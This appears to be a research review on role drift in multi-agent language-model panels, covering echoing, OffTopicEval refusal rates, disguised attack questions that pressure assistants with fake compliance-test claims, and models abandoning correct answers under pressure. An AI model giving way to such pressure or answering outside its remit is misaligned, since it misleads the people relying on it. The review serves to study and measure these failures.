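Echoing was generally rarer between doctor and patient agents, the setting closest to a panel of experts, than in the commercial settings. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of these consultations and the Gemini-2.5 models in 15% to 18%. Llama-3.1-8B echoed more often than in the commercial settings, at 30% compared with 11.5%. The remaining models did not echo. In one failure, the patient agent interpreted its own blood-sugar readings for the doctor and commented that its diabetes was not as well controlled as "we'd like". This is very close to out-of-domain drift, because the patient agent was making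 medical judgements.

Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient protects their roles, but they didn't test this by varying the difference. They also point out that echoing is harder to recognise in a consultation, where a patient can properly discuss symptoms and test results. Some of the fall may therefore come from the difficulty of detecting echoing.

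Giving agents clearer identities only partly reduced echoing. The strongest of three prompts told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue, yet Gemini-2.5-Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations. Making agents state their role in a separate field of every reply reduced echoing to 9%, but the researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not the Gemini models that echoed most. When they inserted reminders of the role into an agent's earlier messages, the agent sometimes copied the reminder into its next reply and the confusion got worse.

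The study shows that agents in conversation can lose their roles. Imitation is a natural explanation, since the agents adopted their partners' language, but the researchers didn't test it against other explanations, for example by changing the partner's style. Agents in a panel can imitate each other only if they see each other's replies. Xu and colleagues arranged their experts in a sequence that allows this. In that setup, a tax agent that has just read an employment lawyer's opinion on holiday pay might add its own.

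### Distance from the role prompt

A role might lose influence as a conversation grows, because thousands of words may separate the system prompt from the user's question. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that echoing, in which a model imitates its conversation partner, began at turn 7.6 on average. They take this as a hint that models give less weight to instructions from far back. But later turns also contain more of the partner's messages, so either distance or imitation would produce the same pattern. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed at all, they did so at around the third or fourth turn.

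Zhang tested distance more directly by placing up to four neutral exchanges between a scene and the companion's question, using four models. For speech in an unknown language, the leak grew by 15.6 percentage points. The experiment supports some effect of delay, although the characters already leaked a great deal with no exchanges in between.

Distance from the role prompt can explain little when a question that straddles domains comes in the user's first message, because the prompt is usually just above it. Distance is a more plausible explanation when a firm has discussed its accounts with the tax agent for an hour and then asks about the designer's holiday.

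### Training to be helpful

Companies that make general-purpose assistants train them to give replies that people rate as helpful. A reply that covers both halves of the designer question will probably seem more helpful than one that covers only tax. If the training rewards completeness, it raises the neutral odds of answering, and the role prompt has to lower them further to stop the model answering.

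This explanation is a conjecture. Shekkizhar and colleagues propose a version of it for echoing. They argue that assistants mostly learn to act for the business side of a conversation, so a model playing a customer tends to slip back into serving one. Customer agents did account for more of the echoing than seller agents, but part of the difference may come from the choice of models. The researchers describe the three seller models as having low echoing rates, while the customers included many weaker models. They did not run a direct test, which would compare how often the same model answers out-of-domain questions before and after helpfulness training.

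Helpfulness training would still affect questions that straddle domains more widely than the other proposed causes. It could take effect from the first message, in an agent that works alone, has no conflicting instructions and was not trained jointly with other agents. Even methods meant to keep agents in their roles can introduce it. Wan and colleagues generated examples of role conflicts using a prompt under which an agent asked about something outside its expertise must admit this but "should still try to be helpful from its role's perspective". A tax agent that learned this rule might tell the firm that holiday pay is a matter for an employment lawyer, but give its opinion anyway.

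## How often agents answer outside their remit

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often single agents answer questions that their prompts clearly forbid them to answer. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants and tested them on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six commercial ones.

### Twenty-one assistants and three sets of questions

The assistants do office and customer-service work. BankHelper explains how to check a balance or activate a card, MediScheduler books medical appointments, and HRHelper answers questions about payroll, benefits and leave. Each has a prompt of about a page that lists what it may and may not do, warns it about users who try to talk it out of its role, and gives the exact sentence it should use to refuse. HRHelper's prompt, for instance, forbids tax, legal and financial advice. These prompts therefore make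 the developer's intent much clearer than AG2's finance prompt does, which only lists subjects.

Lei and colleagues asked each assistant three sets of questions. For the in-domain set, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per assistant from the assistant's prompt. Three people checked the questions, and the researchers kept only those that all three considered in-domain.

The plain out-of-domain set has 3,351 short questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to professional accounting. Every assistant received the same questions.

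For the last set, Llama-3.3 70B rewrote the plain questions to look like part of each assistant's job. A question about the largest planet might reach HRHelper as a leave-request form with four planets in a dropdown menu. Llama was also told to pressure the assistant, for example by claiming that the exchange was a compliance test or that a refusal would break an audit. These reworded questions are attacks and don't resemble the off-topic questions an ordinary client would write.

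A second model judged that the rewriting had preserved the content of about 98.6% of the questions, but that figure may be too high. When five models answered both the original questions and the versions written for BankHelper, only 73% to 77% of their answers matched, and their accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the rewritten versions. The rewriting seems to have made many questions harder or altered their content. This matters less for counting refusals, because an altered astronomy question is still outside a bank assistant's domain.

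### One score from three rates

The acceptance rate, AR, is the percentage of in-domain questions that an assistant answers. The refusal rate, RR, is the percentage of out-of-domain questions that it declines, averaged over the plain and reworded sets. Lei and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call the operational safety score:

OS = (2 × AR × RR) / (AR + RR)

Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-domain questions and refused 69.73% of the plain out-of-domain questions and 4.21% of the reworded ones. Its score works out as follows:

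RR = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97

OS = (2 × 99.62 × 36.97) / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93

An ordinary average of 99.62 and 36.97 would be about 68. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower rate, so answering questions within its domain doesn't make up for an assistant's failure to refuse those outside it. An assistant that answers every question or refuses every question scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

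Two assistants can get nearly the same score while making opposite errors. Mistral 24B scored 79.96 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 79.90. Mistral refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Flash-Lite answered nearly all of those, but it also answered most of the reworded questions, which it should have refused. A developer choosing between them would need to know how often each assistant makes each error.

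### What the models did

The table gives results in English for ten of the models, as percentages except for the score.

| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Plain out-of-domain questions refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
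| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

The best commercial models of 2025 refused almost all the plain out-of-domain questions and few of the in-domain ones. Results for open-weight models varied widely. Across the 12 in the paper's main table, assistants accepted 88% of in-domain questions on average. They were instructed in their prompts to decline out-of-domain exam questions, but refused an average of 70% of the plain ones and 26% of those reworded to disguise them.

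The paper's introduction gives different averages, with failure rates of 12.24% on plain questions and 70.72% on reworded ones. The first matches the results of only three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The second is the rise in their failure rate, in percentage points. According to the tables, they answered 83% of the reworded questions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. It answered 92% of the plain questions but refused most of the reworded ones, which were supposed to be harder to refuse. Lei and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The model may have refused because the mentions of audits and compliance tests resembled manipulation, whereas a simple question about anatomy did not.

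Larger models usually did better, but there were exceptions among the Qwen-3 models that answered without first reasoning. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 79.28, slightly above the version with 235 billion. The 1.7-billion version scored 17.40, well below the 0.6-billion version's 30.78.

The researchers repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi. In Hindi, the same 12 open-weight models refused 44% of the reworded questions on average, compared with 26% in English, but they also accepted fewer in-domain questions (81%, compared with 88%). They refused 70% of plain questions in both languages. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be because the models are more likely to refuse anything long in Hindi. The refusal and acceptance rates are a better guide than the combined scores, because the combined scores printed for the Gemma and Phi models in Chinese and Hindi do not match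 the paper's formula.

All these rates come from long, explicit prompts. When Lei and colleagues cut the prompts down to their opening paragraph, which describes the role, Llama-3.3 70B refused only 18% of the plain questions. The shortened prompts are probably closer to one that says little more than "You are a tax adviser".

The rates in the table date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the commercial models. Newer models may well do better, as recent proprietary ones did in Zhang's role-playing scenes, though keeping a secret in a story is a different task from declining a client's question. Lei and colleagues got two of the high scorers of 2025, Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5, to answer a forbidden programming question by disguising it further, using a method they chose not to publish.

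### Reasoning models

Most of the Qwen-3 models answered outside their role more often when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before replying, even though reasoning first could give a model a chance to notice that a question is outside its role.

| Qwen-3 model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 32B | 71.61 | 34.17 |
| 30B | 65.10 | 88.64 |
| 14B | 71.89 | 49.39 |
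| 8B | 79.28 | 42.12 |
| 4B | 50.92 | 78.74 |
| 1.7B | 17.40 | 3.80 |
| 0.6B | 30.78 | 12.31 |

With reasoning, the 32B model refused 37.91% of plain questions, down from 96.52%. Lei and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find reasons to accept a question. That could explain the five models that got worse, but the 30B and 4B models improved a great deal. The 30B model's refusals of reworded questions rose from 23.95% to 93.10%, and it accepted nearly as many in-domain questions as before.

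For the two exceptions, the 30B and 4B sizes, the researchers compared two separately released models, one for reasoning and one for direct answers. For each of the other five sizes, they list a single model for both modes. The improvement could come from how Qwen's developers trained the newer reasoning models, so the table can't show the effect of reasoning by itself. The results still give developers good reason to test a model in the mode in which it will run.

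### After one lapse

A single question and answer is an easy test for an agent, because its instructions are recent and it has not yet broken any of them. To see what happens after an agent breaks one, Lei and colleagues first gave HRHelper a reworded question that the model had accepted in the main test, then asked another out-of-domain question. These are the refusal rates for the second question, with the rates for a new conversation in brackets.

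| Model | Plain question refused after a lapse | Reworded question refused after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 52.99% (99.60%) | 2.79% (68.92%) |
| Phi-4 15B | 58.67% (87.55%) | 8.28% (66.69%) |
| Qwen-3 30B | 80.64% (99.90%) | 69.54% (94.89%) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.06% (97.66%) | 23.28% (74.16%) |
| Mistral 24B | 99.27% (99.86%) | 29.17% (92.92%) |

All five models were easier to fool with a second disguised question than with the first. They differed on plain questions, and two kept refusing nearly all of them. A panel's developer should probably worry most about models like Llama, because an agent that has answered one employment law question outside its remit might keep answering employment questions for the rest of the conversation.

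HRHelper is unusual, however. In a fresh conversation, its Llama version refused 68.92% of reworded questions, while Llama averaged 4.21% across all 21 assistants. If both figures are right, the other 20 assistants averaged only about 1%. So the choice of role and prompt can matter as much as the choice of model, and results from HRHelper may not hold for the other assistants.

The fall might also have nothing to do with the lapse, since any earlier exchange, even a proper one, could weaken an agent's refusals. An appendix partly addresses this with BankHelper, which answered ordinary banking questions before it received an out-of-domain one. As the number of banking questions grew, Llama and Phi-4 refused fewer plain out-of-domain questions. Gemma and Mistral changed their decision on 3% to 6% of them, and Qwen-3 went on refusing about 99%. The effect was larger for most models when the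 questions were reworded, and Gemma's refusals weakened most. Legitimate conversation therefore explains some of the fall, but how much the lapse adds is uncertain because the two experiments used different assistants.

### Counts from agents at work

Tests of agents on longer tasks also touch on this problem, though they count different things. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucination in agents that use websites, office software and other tools. One of its six risky situations is the "out of scope" query, a question that fits the conversation but goes beyond the agent's task. In the paper's example, an agent has to ask a colleague, Sarah, to approve the deletion of several code repositories. She asks it something outside its task, and it replies "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it has seen. It should have said that it didn't have the information.

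Zhang and colleagues make such moments repeatable by freezing the agent's task, history and surroundings just before the risky step. They ask different models for the next action, and another model judges whether that action is faithful to the context. This method is useful for studying drift because it puts every model in the same position. But it detects invention, so it would miss an agent that drifts without inventing anything.

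In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems, on work such as programming and mathematics. They sorted the failures into a taxonomy of 14 types, called MAST. One type, disobeying the role specification, accounts for 1.5% of the failures.

The 1.5% figure is a share of labelled failures, not of runs. If the average run had two labelled failures, for example, agents could have left their roles in as many as 3% of runs. The category is also closer to role drift than to out-of-domain drift. Teams that write software seldom include both a tax adviser and an employment lawyer, for example, so they offer few occasions for the out-of-domain drift seen in expert panels.

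How the agents share information also matters. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that directs the agents. When each agent keeps its own context, some of MAST's failures, such as repeating a step, do not arise in the same way. Others get worse, and the paper lists agents probing their environment as a more serious form of disobeying a role. So a low figure from teams with a shared workspace is weak evidence about experts who work separately.

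### Quiz questions and neighbouring subjects

OffTopicEval remains the most direct of these measurements, but its questions are much more obviously off-topic than the designer's holiday example. Astronomy is clearly outside HRHelper's domain, whereas a firm that asks a tax agent about notice periods has made a reasonable mistake, if any.

To choose the out-of-domain questions, Lei and colleagues had a small model compare each exam question with an assistant's prompt and label it in-domain, related but out-of-domain, or unrelated. In one example given to the model, an adviser on children's nutrition is asked which blood-sugar reading confirms diabetes in adults. That question counts as related but out-of-domain, which is the sort that matters in a panel.

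The paper does not specify whether the related questions stayed in the final set. Even a strict filter would have sorted them imperfectly, because the model compared each question with one assistant chosen at random, and the researchers then put the question to all 21. A question about professional accounting might have passed as unrelated to TripPlanner, which suggests holiday activities, and then gone to LoanGuide, whose subject is much closer to accounting. The test therefore probably includes some adjacent questions. The paper does not break down the results by subject, so readers cannot tell whether assistants answered these questions more often than the rest.

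The in-domain set has a similar gap. Lei and colleagues kept only questions on which three people agreed, which ensured that every refusal counted against an assistant was a real mistake. This also removed the questions on which reasonable people differ, which are common where two professions meet.

Lei and colleagues defend the use of easy questions by arguing that a model that can't recognise an obviously out-of-domain question can't be trusted to follow a subtler policy, and that control has already failed if a model answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one. The first argument is reasonable but limited. A bad result on astronomy questions is a warning, but a good result is much less reassuring, because the agent may have declined only the questions that were obviously outside its domain. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of the exam questions, but it might still answer whenever a firm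 asks whether it owes its freelancers holiday pay.

OffTopicEval records whether an assistant answered or refused, but a question that straddles two domains needs both responses. When the firm asks the tax agent, "Is she self-employed, and do we owe her paid holiday?", the agent should answer the tax part and decline the rest.

| The tax agent's reply | Answered or refused | Tax part answered | Drift |
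|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the whole question | Refused | No | No |
| Answers on tax and refers the holiday question to the employment lawyer | Answered | Yes | No |
| Answers on tax and adds that no holiday is due | Answered | Yes | Yes |
| Says only that no holiday is due | Answered | No | Yes |

Counting refusals puts the best reply in the same "answered" category as the two that drift. If a developer treated every answer as a failure, the agent could get a perfect score by declining everything.

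The assistants' prompts contain a rule for mixed requests. Given a message such as "Before explaining payroll, show me how to hack WiFi", HRHelper should ignore the irrelevant half and deal with the rest. The rule is easier to apply to hacking than to holiday pay. The exam doesn't test whether the assistants can follow it, because each question has only one subject, even when a long story surrounds it.

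### A test for straddling questions

A better test would use pairs of agents from neighbouring fields, such as tax and employment law, or cardiology and pharmacy. Specialists from both fields would write the questions together. Before giving any model a question, they would divide it into parts, assign each part to a remit and list the facts that both agents may discuss, such as whether the designer can send a substitute.

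Each question would then go to the tax agent in three versions. The first would cover only whether the designer is self-employed for tax, the second only whether the firm owes her holiday, and the third both. Comparing them would show whether combining the subjects makes the agent more likely to answer the holiday question, which is outside its domain. Suppose it answered that question in 40 of 200 cases when it stood alone and in 110 of 200 when it came with the tax question. Drift would have risen from 20% to 55%, and a developer who had tested only separate questions would have missed most of it. With 200 independent questions, the margin of error on the 55% would be about seven percentage points.

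The specialists would mark individual claims instead of whole replies. Two rates would follow:

Coverage = parts inside the remit that the agent answered / all parts inside the remit

Drift rate = replies with at least one drifting claim / all replies

A claim would count as drifting only if it met the three conditions set out earlier. An agent that refused everything would have a drift rate of zero, but its coverage would also be zero. Reporting the two rates side by side would be best, because a single score can easily rate an overcautious agent the same as a careless one.

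The researchers would also need to vary the prompt, with one version giving only the role and another adding the remits of the other agents on the panel. Running the same questions with no expert role would show how much effect each prompt has. A smaller set of exam questions would make the results comparable with OffTopicEval and show whether agents that refuse astronomy questions also refuse questions about employment law.

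Marking so many claims by hand is expensive, and a language model could do much of it once the specialists had checked a sample of its marks. The check matters because models disagreed when judging echoing, and the boundary between tax and employment law is at least as easy to dispute. The specialists should also mark whether each drifting claim is true. If nearly all are true, the developer might widen the tax agent's remit.

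## How answers outside the domain create spurious disagreement

Suppose the tax agent answers that the firm's designer "is self-employed" and the employment-law agent answers that she "is not self-employed". Both could be right, but a coordinator that compares the two replies will record a disagreement. It may then start a debate, take a vote or warn the firm that the agents disagree.

In a genuine disagreement, two qualified agents answer the same question and reach different conclusions. For example, two employment-law agents may both read that the designer can send a substitute only with the firm's approval, but differ over whether that limit makes her a worker. The firm should hear about this, because a tribunal might go either way. A disagreement is spurious when the conflicting outputs aren't two qualified answers to the same question. This can happen because agents use the same word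 while answering different questions, because an outsider contradicts the responsible expert, because a critic's role requires it to object, or because a model's answers vary from run to run.

### One word, two questions

David Chalmers offers a test for the first kind of conflict in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Roughly, he counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. William James gave the classic example. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people agree on one of these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

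Chalmers's test is to ban the suspect word. The parties then look for another sentence, written without it, that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was verbal. (He allows that a few concepts may be too basic to restate in other words, but "self-employed" isn't one of them.)

Without the word "self-employed", the tax agent's claim becomes "She pays her own income tax and National Insurance", and the employment-law agent's becomes "The firm owes her paid holiday." Both can be true, so the agents no longer appear to disagree. Naming the purpose also removes the conflict, since "self-employed for tax" is compatible with "not self-employed for employment rights". A coordinator could avoid flagging spurious disagreements like this one by comparing only claims tagged with the same domain.

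The test gives a different result if the tax agent writes, "She is self-employed, so you don't owe her paid holiday." After the ban, the reply still includes "You don't owe her paid holiday," which the employment-law agent denies. Naming the purpose can't reconcile the replies, because the tax agent has gone outside its domain and both agents are now answering the question about holiday.

### An outsider contradicts the expert

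The two answers do contradict each other, but the developer assigned the holiday question to only one of the agents, so the coordinator has one specialist opinion, even if the replies are labelled as coming from two specialists. If the agents are one model with different prompts, the tax agent's answer is more like a second reply from the same adviser than an independent opinion.

Agents with different domains can still have a real disagreement. Both agents need to know whether the designer can send a substitute. If they interpret the same clause of her contract in opposite ways, they disagree about a fact within both domains, and a coordinator that ignored the tax agent would miss the disagreement.

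### A critic that has to object

Some panels include a critic or verifier that looks for faults in the other agents' work. The verifier mentioned earlier keeps sending back good answers, which can turn a successful run into a failure. Shen and colleagues call this over-rejection.

They also had an untrained supervisor intervene at every handoff in a team of five agents that searched for answers to factual questions. The supervisor had to either add a note or send the work back. The team's F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 42.5 to 35.3, and the agents took 24.1 turns per task instead of 9.2. After they trained the supervisor on the results of its interventions, the team scored 47.8, so supervising every handoff can help if the supervisor is good at it.

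An objection from an agent whose role is to object is weak evidence that anything is wrong. The coordinator can test the critic by also giving it the opposite answer. If it objects both to "The firm owes her holiday" and to "The firm doesn't owe her holiday", the fact that it objected doesn't help the coordinator choose between them. An argument in one of the objections may still be sound, and the coordinator can assess it separately.

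### The same agent, run twice

A model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same agent can give different answers to the same question. If it calls the designer a worker in 90% of runs and self-employed in the rest, two independent runs will conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini the same 224 medical yes-or-no questions in January and July 2026, and 4% of its answers differed. In their main experiment, five models changed between 3.4% and 13.1% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any opposing view. The request to reconsider may have caused some of those changes.

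Longer tasks leave more room for variation. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, had teams of agents write a set of short programs, each five times. They compared pairs of attempts at the same program and counted a match if both worked or both failed with the same type of error. For teams built on Qwen 2.5 7B, 71% of pairs matched, compared with 24% for teams built on Llama 3.1 8B.

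This variation is still informative. If an agent classifies the designer as a worker in six runs out of ten, its answer is uncertain, and the coordinator should tell the firm so. Reporting the variation as a disagreement between two experts would be misleading.

### False alarms in a panel of four

A calculation with invented numbers shows how many disputes drift could produce. Suppose a yes-or-no question falls within one agent's domain, and this expert always answers and is right 90% of the time. The other three agents are outsiders. Each answers half the time and, when it does, is right 70% of the time. All four agents' errors are independent.

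When the expert is right, an outsider contradicts it by answering wrongly, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. When the expert is wrong, an outsider contradicts it by answering correctly, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The chance that at least one of the three outsiders contradicts the expert is therefore:

If the expert is right: 1 − 0.85³ = 0.386

If the expert is wrong: 1 − 0.65³ = 0.725

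Share of questions disputed = 0.9 × 0.386 + 0.1 × 0.725 = 0.420

Share of disputes in which the expert was right = (0.9 × 0.386) / 0.420 = 0.83

About 42 questions in 100 look disputed, and the expert was right in about 35 of them. If the outsiders had answered only questions in their own domains, there would have been no disputes.

The disputes flag about seven of the expert's ten errors, but the coordinator can make little use of them. If it takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random, the panel is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. If ties go to the expert, the panel is right 89% of the time. The best possible rule is to overrule the expert only when all three outsiders answer and contradict it. That raises accuracy to 90.1%, a gain of about a tenth of a percentage point over the expert alone.

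The share of questions that look disputed depends heavily on how often agents answer outside their domains. If each agent answered only a tenth of the questions outside its domain, the share would be about 10% instead of 42%.

### When the agents are copies

The assumption of independent errors is hard to defend when the agents run on the same model. If that model has learned the wrong rule about holiday pay, the tax agent and the employment-law agent will probably both repeat it, so the coordinator will detect no disagreement.

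Suppose that half the time an outsider answers, it gives the same answer as the expert, right or wrong, and otherwise behaves as before.

| Outsiders | Questions disputed | Disputes in which the expert was right | Expert's errors that cause a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the expert | 42% | 83% | 73% |
| Repeat the expert's answer half the time | 23% | 81% | 44% |
| Always repeat the expert's answer | 0% | No disputes | 0% |

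Shared errors therefore make disputes rarer, but the expert is still usually right when one occurs. Shared errors have a larger effect on how reliable agreement is. An undisputed answer is wrong about 5% of the time when the outsiders are independent, about 7% when they repeat the expert half the time, and 10% when they are perfect copies, which is the same error rate as the expert alone.

Experiments on debate suggest that real copies of a model share many errors, especially after they read each other's replies. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model debate a large set of questions, and ran the experiment with three open-weight models. As a control, the copies reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Compared with a vote among independent agents, debate improved accuracy by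 about one percentage point for two models and by a smaller, inconclusive amount for the third. But all three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. By the researchers' measure of independence, three debating copies counted as roughly one independent opinion.

### When the expert gives way

When agents in a panel read each other's replies, a spurious disagreement can change the expert's answer before the coordinator sees it. Tang and Lin tested this on 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each accompanied by an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, specialised in the relevant field, had given the opposite answer. The supposed specialist gave no reasons.

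Whether such a challenge helps depends on which answers the model changes. Let a be the share of its initial answers that are right, b the share of its wrong answers that it reverses, and h the share of its right answers that it reverses. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer always corrects it and reversing a right answer always spoils it, so:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

The change is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, because it has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

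| Model | Initial accuracy | Ratio needed to break even | Actual ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 6.7 | 1.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 5.8 | 1.1 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 8.7 | 2.2 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 4.9 | 4.0 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 7.1 | 5.8 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 8.3 | 1.8 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 2.3 | −4.8 |
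| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 8.8 | 2.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 8.3 | 11.0 | +0.4 |

The first five models answered the full set of questions, and all of them lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The other four are newer and answered a separate set of 250 questions with different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to beat its break-even ratio. It avoided a loss mainly because it rarely changed its answers. It reversed only seven, four for the better and three for the worse, for a net gain of one question.

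The word "specialised" accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 5.2 points lower when the dissenter was labelled a specialist than when it was anonymous. The label made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which lost most of its accuracy to the disagreement itself.

These results apply to drift only indirectly, because Tang and Lin described the dissenter as a specialist in the right field, whereas a tax agent that comments on holiday pay is a specialist in the wrong one. In a smaller test, they described the dissenter as having "no special expertise" in the field. GPT-4o-mini then reversed 7.0% of its answers, compared with 18.6% when a specialist disagreed, and Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 8.1%, compared with 21.9%. The tax agent fits neither description exactly, so its influence may lie between the two. A coordinator that attributes its reply to "another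 expert" would probably push that influence towards the higher figures.

The dissenter also gave the opposite answer every time, so its dissent carried no information about whether the model was right. Real outsiders contradict an expert more often when the expert is wrong. In the panel of four with independent errors, the odds that the expert is right in a disputed case are about 4.8 to 1 (0.83 to 0.17), so the expert would need a ratio of 4.8 to break even, not 9. Mistral 7B's ratio would be enough, but GPT-4o-mini's would fall well short. If the expert in that panel gave way as readily as GPT-4o-mini did to a specialist, its accuracy would fall from 90% to about 86%. With the rates for an anonymous dissenter, it would fall to about 88%. These figures combine an invented panel with rates from a different setting, so they only indicate the likely size of the effect.

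An agent that answers outside its domain will usually also give a reason, such as "because she pays her own tax". In another of Tang and Lin's tests, the specialist supplied a two-sentence argument. Five older models reversed their answers 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points more often than when the specialist gave only an answer. The amount of filler text in the prompts also changed, so the argument may not account for the whole increase. The four newer models showed no significant increase.

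When an expert agent switches to another agent's answer, the explanation it gives may not be the real reason. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read the others' replies and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one when interrupted, compared with 22.3% of agents that changed their answer without reading anyone else's. So an employment-law agent could adopt the tax agent's view and only then write a plausible legal argument for it.

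Tang and Lin also told the model to revise its answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, this instruction cut right answers lost from 171 to 76 when the dissenter gave no reasons. When the dissenter gave reasons, the instruction significantly reduced such losses for only one of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4, which lost 20.2% of its right answers instead of 24.7%.

### Compromise with the expert

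A group can also lose an expert's answer by compromising between it and the other members' answers. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied this in teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their survival value after an imagined crash landing on the Moon. The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's ranking, so lower scores were better.

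One agent that had NASA's reasoning and worked alone scored about 15 (lower is better). A team of four agents that all had it scored 16.2, which suggests that discussion does little harm by itself. When only one of the four had it, the score rose to 25.4, even though the team was told which agent was the expert and instructed to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. In one transcript, the expert explained that a heating unit wasn't very useful because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent replied by proposing to move the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to fall further behind their expert on this task (a correlation of 0.55).

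An automated search found a stronger prompt, which told agents to copy the expert exactly. In that experiment, the team's score improved from 23.2 to 16.8 (lower is better), still worse than the expert's 13.6. But a team whose members all copy one agent gains nothing from the other agents.

The three non-experts resemble the other agents in a panel where only the employment-law agent can search tribunal decisions. However, all four agents in the study had to rank every item, so the non-experts weren't drifting outside their domain. Holiday pay also leaves less room for compromise than a ranking does, since the firm either owes it or doesn't. A coordinator might still reach a similar compromise by telling the firm the position is "unclear" when the employment-law agent had given a definite, correct answer.

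Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on five sets of benchmark questions. In their main result, teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the score they would have reached by always choosing a member with the right answer when there was one. They describe these losses in the abstract as occurring even when teams knew who the expert was, but the figures come from teams that had not been told.

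For teams that had been told which agent was best for each problem, the same formula gives gaps of 3.7% to 24.2%. These teams also beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they scored 60%, compared with 52% for that member. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The result is encouraging for panels with clear remits, because the coordinator can look up which agent is responsible for a question. But the coordinator can't tell from a list of remits whether that agent is right on a particular question, whereas the teams in the study were told the best agent for each problem.

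Neither Tang and Lin nor Pappu and colleagues followed a straddling question from an agent's drift through a recorded conflict to the final answer. Tang and Lin created the conflict themselves, and Pappu and colleagues gave every agent the whole task. Researchers could connect the steps by running the same panel twice on the same straddling questions, once unchanged and once with the drifting claims removed before any other agent reads them. Comparing the final answers would show how much harm the drift had done.

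### When disagreement helps

Some conflicts improve a group's answer, so a developer shouldn't try to remove them all. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) held debates among three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Compared with a vote taken beforehand, debate changed accuracy by between -12.0 and +5.6 percentage points. The group with one agent of each kind gained the most, rising from 57.8% to 63.4% on a broad set of exam questions. This fits the idea that different models can correct one another, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. All ten combinations lost accuracy on common-sense questions. Overall, agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

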